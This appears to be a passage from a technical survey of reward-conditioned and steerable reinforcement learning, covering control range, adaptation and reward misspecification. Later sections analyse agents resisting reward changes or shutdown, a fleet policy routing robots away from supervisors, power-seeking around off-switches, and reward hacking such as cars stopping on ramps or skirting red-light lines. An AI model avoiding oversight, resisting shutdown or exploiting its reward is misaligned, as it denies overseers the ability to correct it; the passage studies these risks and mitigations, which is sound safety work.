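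Language models can also set the weights for another agent. In *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for simulated five-a-side football with parameters for ten behaviours. Each parameter changes how much reward the players earn for its behaviour, and is either a number between 0 and 1 or an on/off setting. A separate network, built on a pretrained language model, turns an instruction, such as to defend first and counterattack quickly, into values for these parameters.

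This avoids the hard problem of writing a training rule that decides whether the team has carried out such a vague instruction. The football policy only has to respond to its parameters. But the design adds a new source of error. If the translator chooses the wrong parameters, the team may not carry out the instruction even if the players follow those parameters perfectly.

Ten parameters have too many combinations to practise equally. Sun and colleagues more often sample parameter values under which the policy's actions are already predictable, because they expect the other values to be less likely to produce a distinct style. This speeds up training, but a style that is merely difficult to learn may get less practice, so an operator shouldn't assume that all ten parameters work equally well across their ranges.

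### Range of control

The number of inputs is a poor measure of how much control an operator has. Gigapixel has twelve coefficients, the football policy has ten, AMOR has seven and PROMO has three. The clearest measure of control comes from the PROMO tests, in which Mousa and colleagues tried 100 different preferences in simulation and calculated the rank correlation between each weight and the score on its own objective. This correlation is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher score, and it was 0.93 for efficiency, 0.83 for stability and 0.77 for tracking.

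A rank correlation shows whether behaviour changes in the right direction, but not whether it changes enough to notice. Of the 100 settings, 67 offered a trade-off that no other setting beat on all three objectives. When the researchers merged trade-offs that differed by less than about 3 per cent, 14 remained. So the three weights seem to give an operator about a dozen clearly different ways of walking, which may well be enough.

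Alegre and colleagues report that none of 8,192 AMOR settings was beaten by another. This result is weaker than it sounds, because one setting must at least match another on all seven objectives to beat it. The published benchmark scores for the driving policies come from fixed settings, so they don't measure how well the settings control the policies' behavior.

In language models, the range of behavior depends on the reward models. *Conditional Language Policy* can trade one score against another only where the two conflict, and *Rewards-in-Context* can aim for a particular level of each score. An operator who knows the level of harmlessness they need may prefer target scores, while weights suit someone who knows how much one quality matters compared with another.

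### Cost to default performance

AMOR's flexibility lowered its performance under equal weights. Alegre and colleagues trained a second controller with those weights fixed and compared the two on the sum of all seven objectives. The fixed-weight controller learned faster and still had a higher total when training stopped. The researchers think the gap would shrink with more training, which is plausible but untested.

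Training under many reward weightings does not appear to have reduced PROMO's performance. At the balanced setting, its scores on the three objectives add up to 10.5, compared with 9.3 for a balanced specialist with the same network design. Two established controllers scored between 7.4 and 9.1. PROMO fell in 7.4 per cent of runs and the specialist in 11.0 per cent. PROMO used more energy than any of the others, and its advantage came entirely from better tracking.

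The variety of preferences doesn't explain this gain by itself, so the rest of PROMO's design must matter a great deal. Mousa and colleagues also trained a simpler preference-conditioned agent under the same range of weights. Its average training reward was 23.5, compared with 24.2 to 25.3 for the fixed-weight controllers and 27.5 for PROMO. The comparison is rough because the conditioned agents' averages cover many preferences. PROMO also had an easier task than AMOR, with three weights instead of seven and flat ground instead of about 2,000 recorded movements.

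The driving benchmarks compare whole systems that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of conditioning on performance. The best evidence for driving is still the controlled comparison by Marvi and colleagues, in which conditioning lowered performance by 4.59 points. The evidence for language models is harder to interpret because *Conditional Language Policy* mainly compares its models with other steerable models.

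### Settings the agent never practised

Only PROMO directly tests weights outside the training range. During training, each of the three weights was at least 0.1, because a robot trained with no weight on tracking may never learn to walk. The 100 test preferences came from the full range, down to zero. The training range covers 0.7², or 49 per cent, of all combinations, so about half of the test preferences should have fallen outside it.

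The robot fell in 7.5 per cent of those runs, with the falls concentrated near the extreme preferences. This is encouraging for modest extrapolation, but the average doesn't show how much worse the untrained half was, and the physical robot never went beyond the training range.

AMOR's training covered every combination of weights but kept them fixed within each episode. The weights did change during the pirouette, and the robot still completed it. One success is not enough evidence that sudden changes are safe in general, especially when the robot is off balance.

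The driving policies have a less obvious version of the problem, because a setting can lie inside the training range and still be very rare. Gigapixel's careful setting, used by Rowe and colleagues, puts five weights at the top of their ranges and one at the bottom. Since the simulator draws the weights independently, only one vehicle in a million would have each of the six in the tenth of its range nearest the careful setting. The teacher trained for 25 billion steps in episodes of up to 67 steps, or roughly 370 million vehicle-episodes, and only about 370 of those would come that close. The Tartu researchers likewise tested their policies with all the main weights at their maximum. Designers who already know which setting they will use could draw it more often during training.

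Giving a language model an unfamiliar target score is riskier than giving it an unfamiliar reward weighting. An unfamiliar weighting usually lies between familiar ones, but the model may be unable to write anything that achieves the target score, and a user can't tell from the prompt whether it can.

All of this concerns agents that acted under most of the range of reward settings and were then tested at or just past its edge, whereas an RCRL agent acts under only one setting during training. A useful comparison would be to train a simulated Go2 under the balanced preference with an off-policy algorithm, relabel its steps with rewards for the other preferences, and test it on the same 100 settings as PROMO. If it fell no more often than PROMO and followed the weights as well, a robot of this kind would not need to act under many preferences during training.

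## When preferences change after training

A reward setting that was right during training can go out of date. The work needed to adapt the agent to a new preference depends on what the designer recorded before the change.

| New preference | Example | What the designer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A reward the agent trained on | Raise λ from 0.5 to 1.5 | Change the input |
| A new combination of recorded components | Use a λ that is missing from the list | Interpolate between nearby settings, or relabel the stored steps and train further |
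| Something nobody recorded | Keep vibration away from a new laboratory | Add a sensor, gather new data and train on it |

RCRL's algorithm stores the components of every step, but its implementation for SimbaV2 and BRC computes all the alternative rewards as each step happens, so a designer might keep only those totals. If the reward is a weighted sum, the designer can still recover the components from them. For example, if the reward is progress minus λ times disturbance, a run that earned 7 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1.5 must have had a disturbance of 6 and progress of 10. This may not work for a product. A robot lying on its side scores zero for posture, so it earns zero at every exponent, and the designer can't recover its speed from the totals.

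Some new preferences don't require new data. If the log includes the robot's position and the time, a designer can calculate afterwards how often it passed a ward at night and add that as a reward component. The designer can't do this for vibration if the robot never carried a sensor for it. The robot may also need the sensor's readings as an input, since it can't learn to slow down on floors that shake it unless it can identify them.

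### Further training on HumanoidBench

Nauman and colleagues tested how quickly an RCRL agent improves when it can practise under a different reward. They trained an agent on each of eight HumanoidBench tasks for a million steps, with the other tasks' rewards as the alternative rewards. They then moved each agent to each of the other seven tasks, changed its reward input to match, and trained it there for 250,000 steps. Each agent kept its actor and critic and explored with its existing policy instead of starting with random actions. This gave 56 pairs of old and new tasks, with ten seeds per pair. For comparison, the researchers put an ordinary SimbaV2 agent through the same transfer and trained another from scratch on each new task.

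The March 2026 version of the paper highlights the best pairs, on which the RCRL agent reached up to 40 per cent of optimal performance before any practice and up to 90 per cent after 250,000 steps. The later version's results are much more modest. RCRL improved learning on 40 of 54 pairs (74 per cent), and the average gain in AUC was 5 per cent, with results ranging from a 12 per cent loss to a 25 per cent gain. The number of pairs probably fell from 56 to 54 because the stair and slide tasks share a reward.

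The two sets of figures measure different things. The 90 per cent is a level of performance, and an ordinary agent would have reached part of it without RCRL. If an ordinary agent reached 86 per cent on the same task, for example, RCRL's gain would be less than 5 per cent.

Picking the best pair also tends to pick a lucky one. If the measured gains followed a bell curve with a mean of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 8, about 73 per cent of pairs would show a gain, and the best and worst of 54 would be expected to be near 23 and −13 per cent. Nauman and colleagues found very similar figures, so the pair with the 25 per cent gain needn't be special. Some of the spread is probably real, because each result averages ten seeds and some tasks have more in common than others. Repeating the best and worst pairs with fresh seeds would show how much. Until someone does, an engineer who doesn't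 know which task will come next can expect a gain of about 5 per cent on average, with roughly a one in four chance of no gain.

These experiments also belong in the first row of the table. Every new task's reward was among the alternatives during the original training, so the agent had learned about it by relabelling and then acted under it for the first time. The experiments therefore don't show how well RCRL adapts to a combination it never trained on. But moving between HumanoidBench tasks often changes the obstacles as well as the reward, which makes the test harder than a change of preference in the same building.

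### Whether an agent gains by controlling its setting

If people can change what an agent pursues, the agent might learn to interfere with the change. Suppose an operator at the front desk plans to raise λ from 0.5 to 1.5 when the delivery robot next passes, and a detour around the desk would reduce the robot's progress by 1 unit. After the change, the robot would take Slow, which scores 5.5 under the old reward, while Fast scores 7. A robot that foresaw this and still judged everything by the old reward would expect to lose 1.5 on every delivery after the change, so it would expect the detour to leave it better off after a single delivery.

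RCRL's update leaves this calculation out. The critic's target, r_ψ(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′, ψ), has the same ψ in both terms, and a′ is the action the actor would choose under that ψ. If two actions bring the same reward and lead to the same physical state s′, but one of them causes the operator to change the setting to φ, the target is still identical for both, because it is computed as if the agent will keep acting under ψ. The change could affect the target only if the last term covered a future in which the agent acts under φ. It never does, so training gives the agent no reason to cause the change or to prevent it.

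Another, simpler reason is that the agent always acts under the nominal reward during RCRL training, so the data contain no action that changed the setting. The argument based on the target matters more if the robot keeps learning after people start to adjust the setting.

The result depends on the two physical states being the same. If the operator must stop the robot for five minutes to enter a new λ, the robot loses progress and can learn to avoid the desk for that reason alone. Changing λ remotely avoids this. DrQv2 is also a partial exception, because its target adds up three recorded rewards before it uses the critic's estimate. If the setting changed during those three steps, the robot would choose the later actions under the new setting, which would slightly affect the value.

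Changing ψ within an episode doesn't by itself create an incentive. Nauman and colleagues tested a variant of RCRL that also acts under the alternative rewards and draws a new ψ at every step. When the algorithm replays a step, it still uses a single ψ on both sides of the update, so the indifference survives. The incentive appears if the update uses whichever setting comes next:

r_ψ(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′, ψ′)

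Here ψ′ is the setting at the next step. On-policy algorithms effectively use this form when they add up the rewards an agent received while its setting was changing. The best route earns 7 at λ = 0.5 and 4.5 at λ = 1.5, so the robot would earn 2.5 more per delivery if it could keep λ at 0.5. If the operator raises λ whenever somebody complains, the robot may learn to avoid people who complain.

This can happen only if the robot's actions affect the setting during training. In AMOR, PROMO and GigaFlow, the simulator draws the weights at random for each episode, so no action can influence them. Even if the weights changed at random during an episode, the agent would only learn to allow for those changes.

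The argument from the critic target doesn't cover a higher-level policy that chooses ψ. AMOR has such a policy, which picks the seven weights for the controller beneath it. If a similar policy set λ for a fleet of delivery robots and earned a reward for each parcel, it would learn to choose a low λ, because choosing λ would be one of its actions. If supervisors on the third floor often overrode its choice, it might also learn to send robots by another floor. Each robot would still be indifferent to its own λ, but the fleet as a whole would be avoiding supervision. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has to check every part of the system that learns.

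### Safe interruptibility

A similar problem arises when people stop a robot instead of changing its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. This gives the robot more reason to stay inside and sort, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

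Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy:

π_actual(a | s) = θI(s)π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a | s)

I(s) is 1 when someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. The button imposes the behaviour π_INT, such as standing still, and works with probability θ. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π still approaches the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

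Whether interruptions affect what an agent learns depends on which next action its update uses. Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, uses the best available next action. Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, uses the next action the agent actually takes, even if the interruption button forced it. In an example by Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on a route where an interruption may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the safe place is worth 1.8. The route is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.8 if the button works at least half the time.

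Sarsa takes the interruptions into account and learns to stay where it is, while Q-learning still values the route at 2 and takes it. Orseau and Armstrong show that updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the imposed one, fixes Sarsa.

RCRL's critic resembles Q-learning in this respect, since a′ comes from the actor under ψ, not from the recorded next action. In both cases, the agent is indifferent to human intervention because the update omits it. But Orseau and Armstrong's proof assumes finitely many states and endless exploration, so it doesn't extend to a neural network that controls a robot's joints.

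Their proof also requires a button that sometimes fails. If it always worked, the agent might never learn what happens beyond the point where people stop it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% of the time after 10,000. A real robot should not have an emergency stop like that, so its designer would have to accept gaps in the data. The same trade-off affects a reward-conditioned robot that keeps learning. If the operator always raises λ near the wards, the robot gathers no new experience of driving fast there.

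The steerable robots and cars that train with PPO have less protection. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm, so it adjusts the policy directly using the results of the agent's recent actions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms that search directly for a policy could easily be made safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), whose tests for learning agents include an off-switch, classes both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

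Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has written the correct reward. Their agent learns the task as if nobody had interrupted it, which is desirable when the interruptions have a cause unrelated to the objective, such as the weather. But if a person stopped the agent because it was pursuing the wrong goal, it will go back to pursuing that goal. Changing ψ can correct the objective itself, so it complements their method.

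### When the robot changes what people want

The cases so far assume that people's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the robot. It is harder to say what the robot should do when its own behaviour changes them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding the person's state of mind to the description of the environment, so an action can change both the physical state and the person's reward function. Someone still has to decide which version of that reward function to use when judging the result.

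Suppose the people in the delivery robot's building start with λ = 1.5, but after three Fast deliveries they get used to the disturbance and their λ drops to 0.5. If the robot always takes Slow, their λ stays at 1.5. The table shows how long the robot has to operate before getting people used to Fast deliveries scores better than always taking Slow.

| Who judges each delivery | When Fast throughout beats Slow throughout |
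|---|---|
| People as they feel at the time | From 8 deliveries |
| People as they feel at the end | From 3 deliveries |
| People as they felt at the start | Never |

If each delivery is scored by people's preferences at the time, the first three Fast deliveries earn 1 each and later ones earn 7, while every Slow delivery earns 4.5. After seven deliveries, Fast is slightly behind, with 31 to Slow's 31.5, but after eight it leads 38 to 36. If all deliveries are scored by people's preferences at the end, the first three Fast deliveries also earn 7 each, because people no longer mind the disturbance.

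Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems make this choice implicitly. A recommender system trained on clicks is closest to the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles the second row, because an answer can influence the person judging it.

A reward-conditioned agent with a fixed ψ belongs in the third row. It has no direct incentive to wear people down, because a change in their preferences doesn't alter how it scores its deliveries. This is an advantage over an agent that learns from live reactions. But the agent can still influence people while pursuing ψ. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his original ambition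 encourages him to become one. He then hates it, which scores −10 per time step, and the assistant keeps encouraging him.

Judging by initial preferences can also lock them in. In another of their examples, Bob would rather not see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he became a believer. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he stops believing, it will make him a believer again.

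A reward-conditioned agent offers a way out that a fixed reward doesn't, because someone can change ψ. This works only if the person who sets ψ still wants something different. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining on fresh preferences wouldn't necessarily free Bob, because he would ask for more of the same. In the delivery robot's building, a survey taken after a month of Fast deliveries would yield λ = 0.5. An operator who entered that number would follow people's current wishes but also confirm the change the robot had caused. A record of the answers people gave before the robot arrived would at least make the shift visible.

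Making the agent plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. Under the first scoring rule, a robot that planned at most seven deliveries ahead would gain nothing by wearing people down. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of problems with two states of mind and a one-way change between them, an incentive to cause the change always appears at a long enough horizon if the average reward is higher afterward. Short horizons also create problems. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later.

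Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count and find a flaw in each. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. If doing nothing scores 0, Fast passes in the delivery example because it scores 7 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1.5. Slow also passes, with scores of 5.5 and 4.5, so the rule doesn't choose between them. If people might come to have λ = 2, Fast would score −2 and fail. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. So the rule is better for ruling out the worst settings than for choosing the best one.

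### Behaviour that most settings favour

Some unwanted behaviour may persist whatever the operator asks for. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call a decision-maker retargetable if changing its parameter can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. They show that a retargetable decision-maker tends to choose from the larger set under most parameter settings.

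Suppose, for example, that a robot can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves five outcomes within reach. There are 720 ways to assign six different values to the six outcomes, and in 600 of them the best outcome requires staying on. Changing the reward therefore often changes which outcome the robot pursues, but staying on is usually still the best first step. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends this reasoning from perfect planners to learned policies, using the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

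The argument doesn't apply to an agent that always makes the same choice, whatever its parameter. Such an agent is not retargetable and may always choose the smaller set. But people want a reward-conditioned agent because they can retarget it, so better steering brings it closer to the theorem's conditions.

The count also treats all assignments of value equally, but a designer chooses a reward for a purpose. When RCRL generates its alternatives by rescaling the nominal reward, every weight keeps its sign, so the alternatives tend to favour doing the same job, which can make the problem worse. With λ = 0.5 as the nominal value, the default range for the delivery robot runs from 0.125 to 2. Slow is worth 6 − λ, so even at λ = 2 it earns 4. A parked robot earns nothing, so delivering is better than standing still at every setting the robot trained on. If the robot can avoid an off-switch and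 carry on with its round, the operator can't discourage that by changing λ.

The robot's indifference to changes in ψ doesn't help with shutdown. The critic's target leaves out changes in ψ, but a shutdown can enter the data as a run that ends early or a long stretch without reward. The critic would then learn a low value for places where people tend to switch the robot off.

A designer could add a component that penalizes avoiding the off-switch, if the robot's sensors or the building's records can detect the avoidance. A hardware switch that the robot can't reach would be more dependable, because it doesn't rely on the penalty's weight being right. To find other such behaviour, the designer can run the trained agent at settings across the whole range and look for unwelcome behaviour that occurs at all of them.

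## Whether changing the reward setting can repair a misspecified reward

Tests of steering and adaptation score an agent by the reward function it receives as input. This is appropriate when people know which reward they want. When the reward is misspecified, the input is wrong, perhaps without anyone noticing, so an agent can score well and still behave badly. Whether a reward-conditioned agent tolerates such an error depends on how we define "tolerate".

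### Three meanings of "tolerate"

Suppose again that the operator of the delivery robot has set λ = 0.5, while the people in the building would want 1.5. A robot that tolerated the error by default would take the Slow route despite the setting. A correctable robot would take Fast until someone entered 1.5, then switch to Slow. A cautious robot would account for the chance that 0.5 is wrong, for example by asking, or by avoiding any route that would be very bad under another plausible weight.

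RCRL trains the agent towards the best behaviour for whatever ψ it receives, even if the reward ψ specifies is wrong. At the nominal setting, λ = 0.5, that behaviour is Fast. From experience relabelled at λ = 1.5, the network learns that Slow is better at 1.5, but the actor uses this only when its input is 1.5. If training worked perfectly, an RCRL agent and an ordinary agent would both choose Fast at the nominal setting and lose 3.5 on every delivery.

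Poor conditioning could produce some tolerance by accident. A network that doesn't distinguish the two weights takes Slow at either setting, which suits the intended reward but would be a mistake if 0.5 were right. An agent that follows its setting more closely has less of this accidental protection.

RCRL doesn't make the agent cautious either, so at most it makes the robot correctable. The agent receives a single specification and acts the same way whether the designer measured λ carefully or guessed it.

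### What the two versions of the RCRL paper claim

In March 2026, Nauman and colleagues claimed that RCRL encourages robustness to misspecified rewards. In the current abstract, they don't mention misspecification and claim only that RCRL improves learning of a predefined objective and, as a secondary capability, allows steering towards related ones.

The paper's current claim is narrower than the earlier one and much better supported. Testing the earlier claim would require training an agent under a deliberately wrong nominal reward, leaving its input unchanged, and scoring its behaviour under an intended reward that it never received as an input. Neither version of the paper reports such an experiment.

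The steering tests on the cheetah, hopper and humanoid come close to testing a misspecified reward. If each alternative reward is what the designer really wanted, the ordinary agent's average of 0.26 measures how well the wrong reward served the designer, and RCRL's 0.58 measures how well the agent did with a corrected setting. The tests don't include the RCRL agent's score on the alternatives with its input left at ψ*. Measuring it would require only more test episodes with the existing agents, with no new training. A score well above 0.26 would be evidence that RCRL tolerates a misspecified reward even when the setting isn't corrected. There is little reason to expect such a score, since both agents pursue the same nominal reward, and an agent that pursues the wrong reward more effectively could even do worse.

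### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how that happens. They wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID social-distancing rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each wrong reward and scored them on the true one. Across these experiments, they mostly varied the size of the agents' networks.

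They sorted the errors into three kinds. A reward has wrong weights if it measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. It has the wrong concept, which they call an ontological error, if it uses one quantity to stand for another, such as average vehicle speed for commuting time. It has the wrong scope if it measures only part of the area or period that matters. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

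| Kind of error | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the clearest case, a car must merge onto a highway. The reward is average speed, but the true objective is commuting time. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose ten cars would all travel at 25 metres per second after the merge. If one stops and the other nine can then travel at 30, the average rises to 27, even though the stopped car never arrives. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a phase transition.

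Nine hand-written rewards are too few to show how common each kind of failure is. Wrong weights may also be more harmful than the table suggests, because it measures harm by whether the true reward fell as agents became more capable. For example, with the wrong λ, the delivery robot loses 3.5 per delivery at every network size. In Riverraid, underweighting smooth movement did not lower the true score as networks grew, but longer training on that reward eventually did.

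A reward based on the wrong concept can also be harmless. Another Riverraid reward gave the agent credit for surviving with as little shooting as possible, while the true objective was the game score. Agents with larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points.

Even a small misplaced weight in a reward can lead an agent away from the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give an agent a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 20 for each delivery and 1 for each minute on its charger, because a charged robot can deliver more. If a delivery takes 30 minutes, delivering gives an average of 0.67 a minute and charging gives 1, so the robot stays on the charger.

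A wrong reward can look correct before an agent is trained on it. Pan and colleagues found that the wrong and true rewards were positively correlated in most of their cases, including some in which the agent exploited the difference. The correlation was higher in the first 1 per cent of training than at the end. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studied the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks again and found that the wrong rewards correlated with the true ones under an ordinary policy, but agents trained on the wrong rewards still exploited them.

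Nobody appears to have run RCRL on these tasks. Its reported benefits are faster learning and higher nominal scores, which are desirable when the nominal reward is correct. If the nominal reward is average speed, they could mean that the car learns to stop on the ramp sooner. Pan and colleagues suggest that optimizing a policy against a distribution of rewards might prevent it from overfitting to one set of measurements. This resembles RCRL, but their single policy would have to do acceptably under every reward, whereas an RCRL agent learns a separate behaviour for each.

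### The case for repair by changing the setting

If RCRL makes an agent correctable, the argument that it can repair a misspecified reward needs four premises:

1. The intended reward is in the family of rewards on which the agent trained.
2. The agent performs well under that reward.
3. Someone notices the error and finds the right setting.
4. The harm done before the correction is tolerable.

The second premise depends on coverage, and the steering scores support it best for rewards close to the nominal one. The third depends on what people can learn about the right setting. Better learning can't fix a failure of the first or the fourth. An agent may follow every setting perfectly and still fail because no setting expresses what people want or because the right one comes too late.

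### Intended rewards outside the family

Wrong weights are the easiest errors to correct, but the family of rewards still has to include the right weights. Rescaling multiplies the nominal weights, so if a designer records a component but gives it zero weight in the nominal reward, its weight is zero in every rescaled alternative too. This would matter for one of the pandemic agents, whose reward ignored political cost. The designer would have to write some alternatives by hand or start with a small positive weight. With factors between 0.25 and 4, though, a starting weight of 0.01 could rise only to 0.04.

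A positive weight also cannot fall to zero, and the charging reward needs a weight of zero to reliably get the robot off its charger. Cutting that reward to a quarter, or 0.25 a minute, would make the robot deliver again. But if a delivery took 100 minutes, delivering would earn only 0.2 a minute, and the robot would stay on its charger.

A designer can widen the range of reward weights to cover larger errors in them, but this would not add new reward components. Nauman and colleagues tried factors of up to 16 on 14 HumanoidBench tasks and report that RCRL still improved nominal learning.

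A designer can repair a reward that measures the wrong thing if the stored data include what is needed to calculate the right one. The glucose agent's reward measured medical risk, but a patient with little money may care more about the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin, and that the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Every stored step includes the dose, because it is the agent's action, so a designer could calculate the cost and relabel the data. A patient with good insurance might prefer the original reward, so a changeable setting would be useful here even if neither reward was a mistake.

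The traffic reward is harder to repair. If the log holds only the average speed at each moment, nobody can work out afterwards how long each car took. Changing the weight on average speed doesn't help, because a positive weight favours stopping the merging car and a negative one favours stopping every car. A reward with the wrong scope has the same problem, because the log has no measurements from streets without sensors.

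Sometimes the error is inside a component. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers reward models for systems that generate answers, and writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is something irrelevant that the preference data happened to reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α = 0.8. An answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0.2 scores 0.52, while a worse answer with q = 0.5 and s = 0.9 scores 0.58. The paper gives an example in which training on such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive beforehand. If r is one component of a larger reward, ψ can only raise or lower the weight on the whole of it. A user who wants more acceptable answers and raises that weight also gets more of s.

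There may also be no reward that produces what the user expects. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the policy the agent finds for it doesn't meet the user's expectations, and includes cases in which the user has wrong beliefs about the agent. For example, if an operator raises the weight λ because they believe the robot can use a goods lift, but it can't, no value of λ will make the robot take that route.

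### A correction that makes things worse

A small change to the delivery example shows what can happen when a weight is wrong and a component is missing. Suppose the back route passes a laboratory whose instruments are sensitive to vibration. Each Slow run does damage worth 8 that the robot cannot sense. A third route, Detour, avoids the laboratory and totals 5 for progress and 2 for disturbance.

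| Route | Recorded score at λ = 0.5 | Recorded score at λ = 1.5 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 5.5 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Detour | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The operator learns that people mind disturbance more than the designer assumed and raises λ to 1.5, the correct weight for disturbance. The robot switches from Fast to Slow. Its recorded score rises from 1 to 4.5, so the change looks like a success. But its true score falls from 1 to −3.5, because the original error in λ had been keeping the robot away from the laboratory.

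When the unrecorded cost is below 2.5, Slow is still the best route and the correction works as intended. Between 2.5 and 3.5, the correction helps, but Detour would be better. Above 3.5, the operator would have done better to leave λ unchanged.

No disturbance weight of zero or more selects Detour, because Slow makes more progress with less disturbance. Negative weights don't either, because they reward disturbance and Fast causes the most. A negative weight on progress could make Detour score higher than the other two routes, but a parked robot would score higher still. Searching more carefully for the right λ therefore won't help. Neither will training the agent better, because an agent that follows λ = 1.5 perfectly goes past the laboratory every time.

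To repair this reward, the designer has to measure the vibration and give it a weight, μ. If a Slow run produces 8 units and the other routes produce none, Slow scores 4.5 − 8μ at λ = 1.5, and Detour becomes the best route once μ exceeds about 0.31. The true value is 1, so a rough guess at μ would probably be enough. The robot would still need enough experience of Detour to follow it, and no earlier setting gave it a reason to take that route.

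### Red lights and stop signs

The driving policies trained in Tartu test the first premise on a real conditioned agent. In the CARLA tests, the cars broke the rules even under the strictest setting for red lights.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports a manual inspection of 110 red-light violations. In about 16 per cent, the car had exploited the reward. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalizes a car for crossing the line while it is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so a car can swing into that lane, drive round the end of the line and pay nothing. The penalty is

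C_red × number of red lines crossed

and any coefficient multiplied by zero is zero. Raising C_red would make crossing the line more expensive and leave the way round it free.

The other 84 per cent probably occurred because training and CARLA define the offence differently. In training, a car committed no offence if it crossed the line before the light changed. CARLA penalizes a car that isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red, even if it has passed the line. So most of these cars had followed the rule used in training, and changing the value of C_red can't make the two definitions match.

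The reward had no penalty for running stop signs. The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, the car had no other vehicle to consider. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The researchers also set up 63 encounters at junctions with stop lines and ran them again with the lines hidden from the cars. Yielding changed in only one encounter, so the policy seems to respond to other traffic and not to the lines.

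Despite these failures, the policy did respond to its weights. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions during training, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs of cars would include one. The conditioning worked where the reward had a suitable component. The proposed remedy for red lights is therefore a new penalty for driving through a junction on red. The researchers haven't found a general rule for whether a car has yielded, and they suggest also learning from human drivers.

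A loophole in the reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. GigaFlow had very few red-light violations with what appears to be nearly the same reward. The Tartu policies also practised under every weighting, unlike an RCRL agent. That difference affects how well an agent learns the available rewards, but an RCRL agent's rewards would still lack the same penalties.

### What happens to features the reward omits

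*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case of a reward that omits features. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. More of each is always better, but resources are limited. A robot gradually changes the world to increase a proxy reward that depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. This would increase the proxy, so the original state would not have maximized it.

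That may not be a disaster if the minimum is acceptable. The second theorem shows when the loss can be unlimited. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states reaching that level form a bounded set, so that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while gains in others make up for it. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below that level if an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

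The example is a content recommendation service with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

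Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that the service starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and the other two attributes at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. If the robot raises revenue and engagement equally at the expense of the other two, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5, so early results would make the proxy look good. The total then falls to 14.1 when the proxy reaches its maximum, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and the others at zero.

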